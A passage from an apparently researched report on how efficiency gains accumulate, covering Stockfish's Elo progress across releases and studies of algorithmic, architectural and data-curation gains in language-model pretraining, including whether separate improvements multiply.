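| 14 | Jul 2021 | 553 | 77 | No Elo figure |
| 15 | Apr 2022 | 628 | 74 | 36 |

Of the eight releases, version 12 supplied 28% of the total gain, or up to 33% with the two other sets of openings that the project tried. Version 12's 174-point gain is nearly twice the gain measured when the project added the network, partly because the release also included other changes made since January. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, gave a lower estimate from the project's tests during development, so the size of the gain depends on the playing conditions.

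Small patches resumed immediately. On the day the network arrived, a developer proposed using it only when the two sides had fairly equal material, since the old formula was faster. The forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817)* records a gain of 17.6 points in the short test, which needed only 3,168 games. In the tournament above, the engine gained about 43 points a year from version 8 to version 11 and about 140 a year from version 12 to version 15. Developers could probably improve a new component more easily than one they had tuned for years. Some of the improvements were also fairly large, since version 15 used the fourth generation of the network's design.

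The network's lead over the handwritten evaluation also grew. It had reached about 250 points by August 2023, when developers deleted the handwritten evaluation, according to a passage from the project's wiki quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Many of the later small gains were improvements to the network, so a fixed number of points can't be attributed to the large change and the rest to small ones.

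Deleting the formula also discarded the patches that had improved it, though the engine kept its search. Other old improvements stayed in use but became less valuable. Endgame tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with few pieces, added about 16 points to version 11, 7 to version 12 and less than 3 to version 15. A stronger engine makes fewer of the mistakes that tablebases prevent, so the gains from tablebases and from other improvements overlap.

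### Draws and hardware

Elo differences shrink when most games are drawn. In long games played at the same speed, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo points from unbalanced openings but by only 72 from more balanced ones. Version 17 lost almost no pairs of games in either match, but the balanced openings produced many more tied pairs. An Elo gain therefore means little unless the match conditions are also reported.

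Self-play can overstate an improvement. Two versions of Stockfish share most of their code, so a version that searches slightly better may exploit the other's mistakes more reliably than those of an unrelated engine.

The project avoids some of these difficulties by measuring how much extra time the older engine needs to match the newer one. Version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 in short games and about 16 times as long in long ones. The 16x figure is an extrapolation, because in the longest test version 14 had only 8 times as long and still lost. This time ratio is the closest chess equivalent of a compute-equivalent gain, and it depends strongly on scale.

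Converting Elo into efficiency by formula can give a very different answer. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the project's data on the value of small speed-ups to treat a gain of d points as an efficiency factor of e^(d/143). By this formula, a two-point gain is a 1.4% efficiency improvement, and a hundred such gains multiply to about 4x. But for the 164 points between versions 14 and 17, the formula gives 3.1x instead of 16x. The data covered speed-ups of 2% to 16%, and extrapolating from them to large gains between modern versions appears to understate progress badly.

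Faster hardware also makes Stockfish stronger, but Fishtest excludes this effect by running both versions on the same machines. In Stockfish's older tests, eight times the thinking time added 218 points, more than the network added when it was introduced. Using eight processor threads instead of one added only 179, because the threads duplicate some work. Newer versions benefit less from extra time. A 20% time handicap weakened version 7 by about 38 points and version 15 by about 25. Hardware and software gains also interact, since the network's advantage over the old evaluation is larger on processors that can do more of its arithmetic at once.

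### The record to 2026

Gains have continued since version 15. The developers announced up to 50 points for version 16 in June 2023 and up to 46 more for version 17 in September 2024. Version 18, released in January 2026, added up to 46 points over version 17, partly through new network inputs that represent threatened pieces. Version 19, released on September 5, 2026, added up to 44 over version 18. Its developers changed the network's inputs and training again, and removed a second, smaller network that they had added in version 16.1.

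The announced gains from version 16 to version 19 add up to 136 Elo points. Pohl (2026), an independent engine tester, played the two versions against each other for 3,000 games at 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move. Version 19 was ahead by 94 points, with an error of about 8. Because Elo is logarithmic, dividing 94 by 136 gives the share of the gains retained, roughly 0.69. The shortfall can't be attributed to overlap alone, because the announced gains are the highest the project measured for each release, and Pohl's games were much longer, with 63% draws across his matches.

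## What drove efficiency gains in language-model pretraining, 2012 to 2023

Progress in solvers and chess engines can be measured by rerunning old versions. Doing the same with a language model means repeating its training, usually without the original data and often without knowing how much compute the developer used. Researchers have therefore either inferred progress statistically from the published results of many models or rebuilt old training methods at small scale and compared them with new ones. The statistical estimates showed a very large total gain that seemed to come from a steady stream of improvements, but researchers who ran the experiments attributed most of that progress to two changes.

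### From 44x to 22,000x

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They retrained well-known networks, mostly using open-source versions, and counted the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. EfficientNet, the most efficient network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, from 2014, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes.

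These totals depend on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the 44x would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also made the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) fall more smoothly during training, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by 2–4x. The chosen accuracy matters too. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and under three weeks for 88%.

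For language models, the most influential estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They trained no models for it. Instead, they gathered the results of about 230 models on three standard collections of text and fitted a formula to them. It starts from a scaling law that DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

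N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the amount of training text, and E is the irreducible loss. The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially with the calendar:

effective N = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and effective D = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Suppose a model from 2016 and another from 2021 have the same size and the same amount of training text, but the later one has a lower loss. The formula credits the difference to the five years between them, and a and b measure how much better methods became each year.

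Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged them by how well they predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending their estimates over 2014 to 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold in the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

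They called the 22,000x gain a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x. They estimated that the Transformer contributed 7.2x, with a range of 3.3x to 45.7x. On a logarithmic scale, 7.2x is about 20% of the 22,000x total. If that is right, four-fifths of the progress came from everything else, which would strongly support the idea that small improvements add up to more than the large ones.

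### Did the statistics mistake scale for skill?

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

His argument is easiest to follow if data is the only input and the irreducible loss is zero. Then

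log(loss) = constant − β × log D − g × Y − β × ε

where g is the yearly improvement in log loss and ε says how much better a developer's methods are than that year's average. The rate of progress, measured in data saved, is g/β. A researcher with published results can see D and Y but not ε. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression credits the data with some of the effect of the methods. This makes β too large and progress too slow. If better methods let a developer get by with less data, β comes out too small and progress looks too fast.

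Whitfill doesn't claim to know which is the case. In his simulations, which use the real dates and dataset sizes, he set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He gives one reason to suspect an overestimate. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, but Ho and colleagues' value is about 0.04. Correcting for that difference alone would divide the growth rate by nine.

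A ninefold cut in the growth rate would reduce the total from 22,000x to about 3x. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI found a 9x advantage for the Transformer over GNMT in translation alone. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and says the two values of β could differ for many reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues' preferred formula leaves out the irreducible loss. This omission makes the fitted effects of both data and time look weaker than they are, so the ratio between them may not change much, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. Whitfill suggests running experiments in which the researcher chooses each model's methods and amount of compute.

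### Taking a modern Transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that they have since revised. They began with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older one, tried several learning rates, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This was the lowest loss that every variant could reach, and is very weak by current standards.

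| Newer component | Older component | What it does | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Transforms the signal inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Tells the network where each word stands | 1.44x |
| Normalisation before each step | Normalisation after it | Keeps the numbers in the network in a workable range | 1.87x |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | Does the same rescaling by a simpler formula | 1.09x |
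| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Set how the learning rate changes during training | Under 1.05x |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | Adjusts the parameters after each batch of text | 1.67x |

None of these gains reaches 2x, and several are about the size of Amodei's small compute multipliers. When Gundlach and colleagues compared their results with the literature, they also found that papers introducing a new component report significantly larger gains for it than later papers that use it only for comparison. Multiplying the gains from the original papers would therefore give too high a total even if the improvements didn't overlap.

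The measured gain from a new method also depends on how carefully the old one is tuned. SGD performed very badly with batches of more than 128 text samples, which would have made AdamW look like a breakthrough. With a batch size of 64 and settings from a 2025 study, SGD came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW.

Some changes were too difficult to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers. The estimated gains were about 1.6x from better tokenisers, about 3x from better datasets, and up to 2x from mixture-of-experts designs, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Multiplying these by the 7.9x gain they measured between an old LSTM and their modern Transformer gives a total of about 76x. The statistical study's estimate of 22,000x is about 290 times as large.

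### Four changes that delivered less than their product

The same experiments provide one of the few direct tests of whether small improvements to language models multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by reverting SwiGLU, rotary encoding, the newer normalisation (two rows of the table) and the learning-rate schedule at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times.

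The retained share is log 1.33 ÷ log 3.55, or about 0.225. At that share, a tenfold total would need about 56 gains of 1.2x instead of 13. A second comparison began with the LSTM and included the move to the Transformer. The product of its separate gains was 21.7x and the measured total was 7.9x, so the retained share was 0.67. At that share, a tenfold total would need about 19 gains of 1.2x.

In both comparisons, the product of the individual gains exceeds the measured gain by a factor of about 2.7, so the higher share in the second does not show that the full set of changes combined better. The second comparison adds the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, a gain of about 6x that raises the product and the measured gain almost equally. The share rises because the same loss from overlap is a smaller part of a larger total.

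Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with an analogy. If a mechanic replaced a modern car's engine with one from a Ford Model T, the old engine might run much worse than it did in its own car, because the other parts don't suit it. Testing every part this way would overestimate how much each had contributed to the progress of cars. Similarly, an old normalisation method may do little harm in a Transformer whose other parts date from the same period, but much more in a modern one. Ablations of a finished model can therefore exaggerate how much each improvement helped when developers first adopted it.

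The result also depends on how the combined gain is measured. The researchers got 1.33x by comparing curves fitted to many models of different sizes. When they compared individual training runs instead, the same four changes gave 2.7x. That would raise the retained share to 0.78 and lower the number of 1.2x gains needed for a tenfold total to about 16. Individual runs may be the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also come from a single small model. With either method, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, but the experiment can't show whether the loss is mild or severe.

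### An advantage that grows with compute

If the small changes account for so little, something else must fill the gap of 290x. Gundlach and colleagues looked for it by training each design at many sizes. Their Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs between 1.6 million and about 20 million. All learned from the same collection of web text, and each design had its own tuning of the learning rate. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the best results at each level of compute C followed these curves:

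| Design | Reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |

The exponents determine how the gain changes with scale. If an LSTM uses compute C, the modern Transformer can match it with compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore proportional to C^0.28, so it grows by a factor of 1.9 each time compute grows tenfold. The small improvements that separate the Retro Transformer from the modern one are nearly scale-invariant. The exponents of these two models are so close that the gain grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute.

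The other scale-dependent change corrected a rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. Under a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 Chinchilla rule, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, the factors are about 2.8 and 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the gain, without training any models. Their equation gives about 1.2x for a run of 10²⁰ operations, 3.7x for 1.3 × 10²², which they take as the 2023 frontier, and 9x for 2 × 10²³. Ho and colleagues had also calculated a gain of 2–4x from this change for the largest models of their time.

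Extrapolating the curves to 2023 gives a total of about 3,360x.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6x | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 2.6x is roughly the 2x gain from mixture-of-experts designs multiplied by the 1.33x gain from the four components of the Retro Transformer. The total was 6,930x in the first version of the paper, and Gundlach and colleagues still give that figure in their ICML abstract.

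This also explains how the statistical study arrived at only 7.2x for the Transformer. Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, which they estimated at 4.6%. Since developers trained larger models every year, their formula would have counted any growth in the Transformer's advantage with scale as progress over time. A steady stream of small inventions would look much the same in their data. They also tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted about as well as the preferred one, so the published results can't distinguish between the two explanations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later statistical study, can't do so either, because it had too few models across different scales to analyse scale dependence.

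### Progress compared with what?

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with increasing compute. The developer could correctly calculate that the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, or that it makes no progress relative to an ordinary Transformer, because that advantage stays at 2x.

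Byrnes draws the same conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He argues that if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 because models became larger, the statistical method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms may not have changed in those years.

Progress at a fixed amount of compute has been much slower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates this from the paper's first version. As the largest training runs grew, efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025, doubling about every 7 months. For a run of 10¹⁸ operations, the gain over the same period would have been 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and nearly all of it came from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better algorithms may have contributed a 20-fold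 gain over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference in two simple models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms help even if compute stays the same. In an extreme scale-dependent alternative, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, so better algorithms help only until A equals T, and further progress requires more compute. The paper treats the experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual model, which is a strong claim to base on such small training runs. Whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more compute depends partly on which model is more accurate.

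### How much rests on the extrapolation

The LSTMs in the experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the 352x applies to a run of more than 10²². The estimate therefore extrapolates the measured trend across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this extrapolation matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they held the coefficients of the curves fixed instead, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. They prefer the first test because the second also changes the loss at the scales where they measured it. The irreducible loss affected the total much less.

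An uneven comparison could also distort the slope. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper and the Transformer's advantage smaller. They tested one alternative, an LSTM with two layers, but it performed worse than the single-layer version at every size.

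The experiments did not test improvements in data, though Patel and Han have since done so directly. One dataset, DCLM, has a claimed tenfold efficiency gain, but most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Datasets are hard to compare by loss because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it.

Ho and colleagues' 22,000x is 6.5 times the reconstructed 3,360x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenisers, errors in the exponents, or many small innovations they didn't examine. Their rough figures for data and tokenisers multiply to 4.8x, which would explain most of the difference. However, Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed collections of text, and Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly on such a test.

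If a long tail of small improvements produced all of the unexplained 6.5x, they and the known scale-invariant improvements would together be worth 17x. That is 28% of the 22,000x on a logarithmic scale, or about sixteen gains of 1.2x that multiply in full. It is more than a tenfold breakthrough but far less than the Transformer's 352x. If the reconstructed changes actually totaled 485x, the unexplained part would grow to 45x, and small improvements could account for almost half of the logarithmic total. At the upper end of the range, 35,860x, the reconstructed changes would explain the entire gain. The experiments make it less likely that small improvements played a large role, but they cannot rule it out because one exponent is too uncertain.

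Mixture-of-experts designs, the largest gain in that group, may also be wrongly labeled "scale-invariant". Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage grows with compute. One estimates it at 7x for 10²² operations and the other at 20x for 10²⁰. These estimates differ considerably, but both are far above the 2x in the reconstruction. If either is close to correct, another single design change accounts for more of the progress, and the long tail accounts for less.

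### How Epoch AI and Byrnes read the evidence

Anson Ho, the 22,000x study's first author, has accepted much of the criticism. Writing for Epoch AI, he calls Whitfill's objection potentially devastating and says that existing estimates probably misattributed a large part of the gains. He gives substantial weight to scale dependence but calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic. He wants someone to repeat the experiments with more compute.

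Ho still thinks software progress is fast. His best guess is about 10x a year, including post-training (the further training that follows pretraining), with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The estimates he collected range from 1.1x to 300x a year. Some of the extremes come from comparing two models released close together. GPT-5 came out one month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹². A comparison over a longer period gives a more moderate rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho puts the improvement at 2–5x a year.

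Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares successive models that each reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any model before them. A weighted average across capability levels gives a 60-fold efficiency gain per year. Since developers can catch up through distillation, this doesn't show that the leaders' best models become 60 times as efficient each year.

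Ho is most troubled by the comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet their designs are fairly similar. He suspects that much of the difference comes from better data and some from scale-dependent changes, but admits that even together these may not explain a gain that large. Capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, while training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

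Byrnes assigns still less to new algorithms. In his February 2026 revision, he credits changes to the core learning method with perhaps another 10x since the Transformer arrived, or about 30% a year. He had originally guessed 3–5x but raised the figure after commenters listed improvements he had left out. One commenter named more than a dozen from recent Chinese models and estimated that Muon, a newer optimiser, is worth about 2x by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, one of its authors replied, so it does not measure the value of Muon and other later changes.

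Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with some $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a reduction of about 600x. He suggests this could come from 6x cheaper hardware, 8x better data, 5x better learning algorithms and 2.5x better hardware-specific engineering. He chose these numbers to fit the total rather than measuring them, but they illustrate how several different sources of progress can multiply into a large fall in cost without any single one reaching 10x.

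### What pretraining accounts leave out

Training loss per operation does not capture improvements that developers consider essential, such as FlashAttention and methods of splitting a model across many chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that even the newer normalisation methods and learning-rate schedules, which brought little gain in their tests, make training considerably more stable. Byrnes also includes techniques that let models work with long documents. Early Transformers could process long passages in principle, but they needed so much memory that the chips sat mostly idle. A series of changes to attention reduced the memory needed. The first of these changes lowered quality, and later ones recovered most of it.

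Post-training is the largest omission. Epoch AI reports estimates of 5x to 30x for many individual post-training techniques, though these apply to particular tasks. Reasoning training, in which a model learns through reinforcement to work through a problem at length before answering, had a similarly large effect. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10x the pretraining compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

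That single change would equal about thirteen gains of 1.2x multiplied together, but the comparison covers only training, and a reasoning model also uses much more compute each time it answers a question. The gain may also depend on scale, because reinforcement learning can reward only the correct answers that a model already finds some of the time. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably works better on larger models, but knows of no experiment that measures its gain across different amounts of compute.

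## Data improvements and model improvements, 2019 to 2025

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not measure how much language models gained from better text. Patel and Han measured this in September 2026 by training models with recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. In their tests, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while six years of better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Most of the data gain came from more careful selection and cleaning of web pages, which is a series of separate steps.

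### From web pages to training text

Most open datasets begin with Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Developers extract the readable text from each page's code, remove duplicates and filter out spam and poor writing. They often mix in other sources, such as Wikipedia and books. More recently they have added synthetic text, which a language model writes or rewrites.

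*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested these stages one at a time with a fixed training recipe. It scored each model on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect score. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, a better extraction program raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1. The best of seven quality filters, a simple classifier, raised it from 27.5 to 30.2, but three of the seven lowered it. The classifier learns from examples of good text, and in models with 6.9 billion parameters, the score was 35.7 when those examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they came from instruction data and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

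Plausible data-processing steps can fail to improve a model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates across 96 snapshots at once. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots but barely improved the model. They then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text deleted from it, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The deleted text produced the better model, because the kept text contained more adverts and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked well.

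Their search for filters resembled Stockfish's search for patches. From more than 50 statistics about the text, they derived 16 candidate filters and kept three, which together raised the average score by about 1%. Applied separately, the filters removed 10.1%, 12.5% and 3.7% of the text. Together they removed about 22%, while independent filters would have removed 24%, so they overlapped slightly more than independent filters would.

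One later filter had a much larger effect. Penedo and colleagues asked a language model to rate 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to keep 1.3 trillion of the dataset's 15 trillion tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words). On MMLU, the test of broad knowledge, a model trained on 38 billion of these tokens matched one trained on 300 billion tokens of the next-best open dataset. This is a gain in data efficiency of about 8x on one test, and the filter was the main new step in making the dataset.

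Rewriting text with a language model can enlarge a dataset as well as clean it. For *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite poor pages in the style of Wikipedia and turn good ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. This added 1.9 trillion tokens to the 4.4 trillion original ones. A model trained mostly on the best part of the combined dataset scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% when the same model used DCLM, Li and colleagues' dataset, instead.

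### Do the steps add up?

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the score of a 530-million-parameter model after each stage of a newer data pipeline. The score was 41.2 after extraction, 42.4 after rule-based filtering, 45.5 after deduplication and 48.2 after a classifier had chosen the best documents. Because the researchers tested each stage on top of the previous ones, the three gains would add up to the total of 7.0 points however much the stages' effects overlapped. Finding out whether a stage has an independent effect requires testing it with and without the others.

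Li and colleagues tested data mixing by replacing a third of several web datasets with Wikipedia, books, code and other sources that developers consider high-quality.

| Web dataset | Score alone | Score with other sources mixed in | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.7 | 25.9 | +2.2 |
| RedPajama (web part) | 24.0 | 25.7 | +1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 25.1 | 26.5 | +1.4 |
| DCLM | 31.1 | 29.9 | −1.2 |

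Mixing helped less as the web text improved, and it lowered the score of the best-filtered dataset. A developer who added the separate gains from filtering and mixing would have overestimated the result of combining them on that dataset.

The gains from extraction and filtering also overlap. An earlier pipeline by Gowtham and colleagues was ahead of DCLM after extraction, but it lost most of this lead once they applied aggressive filters that delete whole documents. In the newer pipeline, one extraction program scored 2.1 points higher than the one they chose, a larger gain than the filtering stage later added. They rejected it because it took eleven times as long and yielded a third less English text, and they left more of the cleaning to later stages.

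With the finished pipeline, a model with 3 billion parameters matched DCLM's overall score with 34% less compute, a 1.5x efficiency gain. Some of this gain may reflect the choice of tests, because one of the pipeline's two classifiers favours documents that resemble practice questions from the nine benchmarks used to design it.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the optimiser, normalisation, position encoding and starting values. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb's makers used a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

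Patel and Han trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they varied the size of the network to find the best division of compute between parameters and text. All models used the same tokeniser and could read passages of the same length. Because loss depends on the text used to measure it, they compared the models by their average score on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, they found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or dataset matched the score of an older one at a given budget.

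| Improvement | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51x | 1.45–1.57x | 12.0x |
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 1.19–1.29x | 3.7x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | | 44x |
| Both together, as measured | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x | 15x |

On a logarithmic scale, data improvements account for about two-thirds of the 44x product of the separate data and model gains. Patel and Han give the joint gain only as an annual rate of 1.57x, which compounds to about 15x over six years. They do not calculate the retained share, but it is log 15 ÷ log 44, or about 0.71. At that share, a tenfold total needs about 18 gains of 1.2x instead of 13. Even if all three annual rates were at the ends of their ranges that favour multiplication, the share would be only about 0.92.

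Overlap may not explain the entire shortfall. Better data alone reduces the required budget from 10¹⁹ operations to about 8 × 10¹⁷, and the better recipe may be worth less than 3.7x at that smaller budget. If it were worth only 1.25x there, the joint gain would be 15x even without any overlap between data and recipe.

### Why additive scores do not show that gains multiply

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations, trained with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations each. They fitted the formula

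score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

and found that it explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12% contains both random noise and any interaction between recipe and data. They trained only one model per combination, so they cannot separate the two. A formula can also fit most of the 49 combinations well and still be wrong about the few that pair the newest recipes with the newest data, which are the ones that matter for the total gain.

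Even a perfect fit of the additive formula would not show that compute gains multiply. Effects that add in points multiply in compute only if every tenfold increase in compute raises the score by the same number of points. Suppose that, with the old recipe and data, raising the score from 40 to 44 takes ten times the compute, but raising it from 44 to 48 takes only a further doubling. If new data and a new recipe each add 4 points on their own, each is equivalent to a 10x compute gain. Together they add 8 points, as the additive formula predicts, but the combined gain is 20x instead of 100x. Multiple-choice scores can follow a curve like this because they stay close to the level of guessing before they start to rise.

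The grid is evidence against a strong dependence, such as a new recipe working only with new data. This is a weaker claim than saying that the gains fully multiply.

### From small runs to large ones

The largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, can train a network of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a common reading of the Chinchilla rule. This budget is about 1,300 times smaller than the compute Gundlach and colleagues assumed for the 2023 frontier. OpenWebText has enough text for a run of this size, so the 12x mainly reflects the quality of the newer datasets and only slightly their much greater size.

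The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The Pile, a dataset with 22 sources including scientific papers, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which consist mostly of questions in ordinary English prose. They expect tests of coding or problem-solving to favour very different data.

The researchers tuned little in the models besides the learning rate. The recipe based on GPT-NeoX did better than GPT-2's at lower compute budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ operations. The GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. The researchers think the true uncertainty in the model gains is larger than their error ranges.

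They also warn against treating the 3.7x as the full value of model research, since they think its main contribution was to let developers use more compute. As networks grow and runs last longer, parameter updates can become far too large or vanish. Changes to normalisation and starting values prevent some of these failures, while mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient forms of attention limit the compute that large models need. These changes help little in runs that would have succeeded without them.

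Patel and Han suspect that their data gains, in contrast, would be smaller in large models. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may absorb it without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Developers now train models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, to make them cheaper to run, so they would have to repeat a strictly filtered dataset dozens of times.

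Some evidence suggests that the gains from better data do not shrink as models grow. In models that process images and text, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that curated data raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points at 1 billion parameters, 15.6 at 2 billion and 21.2 at 4 billion, for answers of equal length. However, three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are small. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten ways to prepare web text stayed much the same between small models and models with 6.9 billion parameters. This supports testing data on small models, but it does not show that the gains remain equally large in bigger ones.

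Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, offer a theory of when such gains last. Let E(w) be a model's error on the target task after unlimited training on data chosen by the method w, and let w₀ be the uncurated baseline. Curation gives "advancement" if

E(w) < E(w₀)

and "acceleration" if it only reaches the same error with less data. If the baseline's training text already matches the target, advancement is impossible, since a fully trained baseline has the lowest error that any model of its kind can reach on that target. Wang and colleagues tested five methods of setting the proportions of seven text sources, in a case where training data and target nearly matched. The models' average perplexity, a measure of error derived from the loss, ranged from 19.66 to 20.17. Equal proportions gave 19.71, with an uncertainty of 0.17, so the methods achieved essentially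 nothing.

A model's advantage in score can shrink even when its compute-equivalent gain does not. If both models approach the same limit, their scores converge even if one always needs a twelfth of the compute that the other needs. With advancement, the baseline can never catch up, so the gain eventually has no finite value. Web pages are very different from exam questions, so by this theory some of the gains that Patel and Han measured could persist in large models, on text and tasks like those in the exams.

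### Is most software progress data progress?

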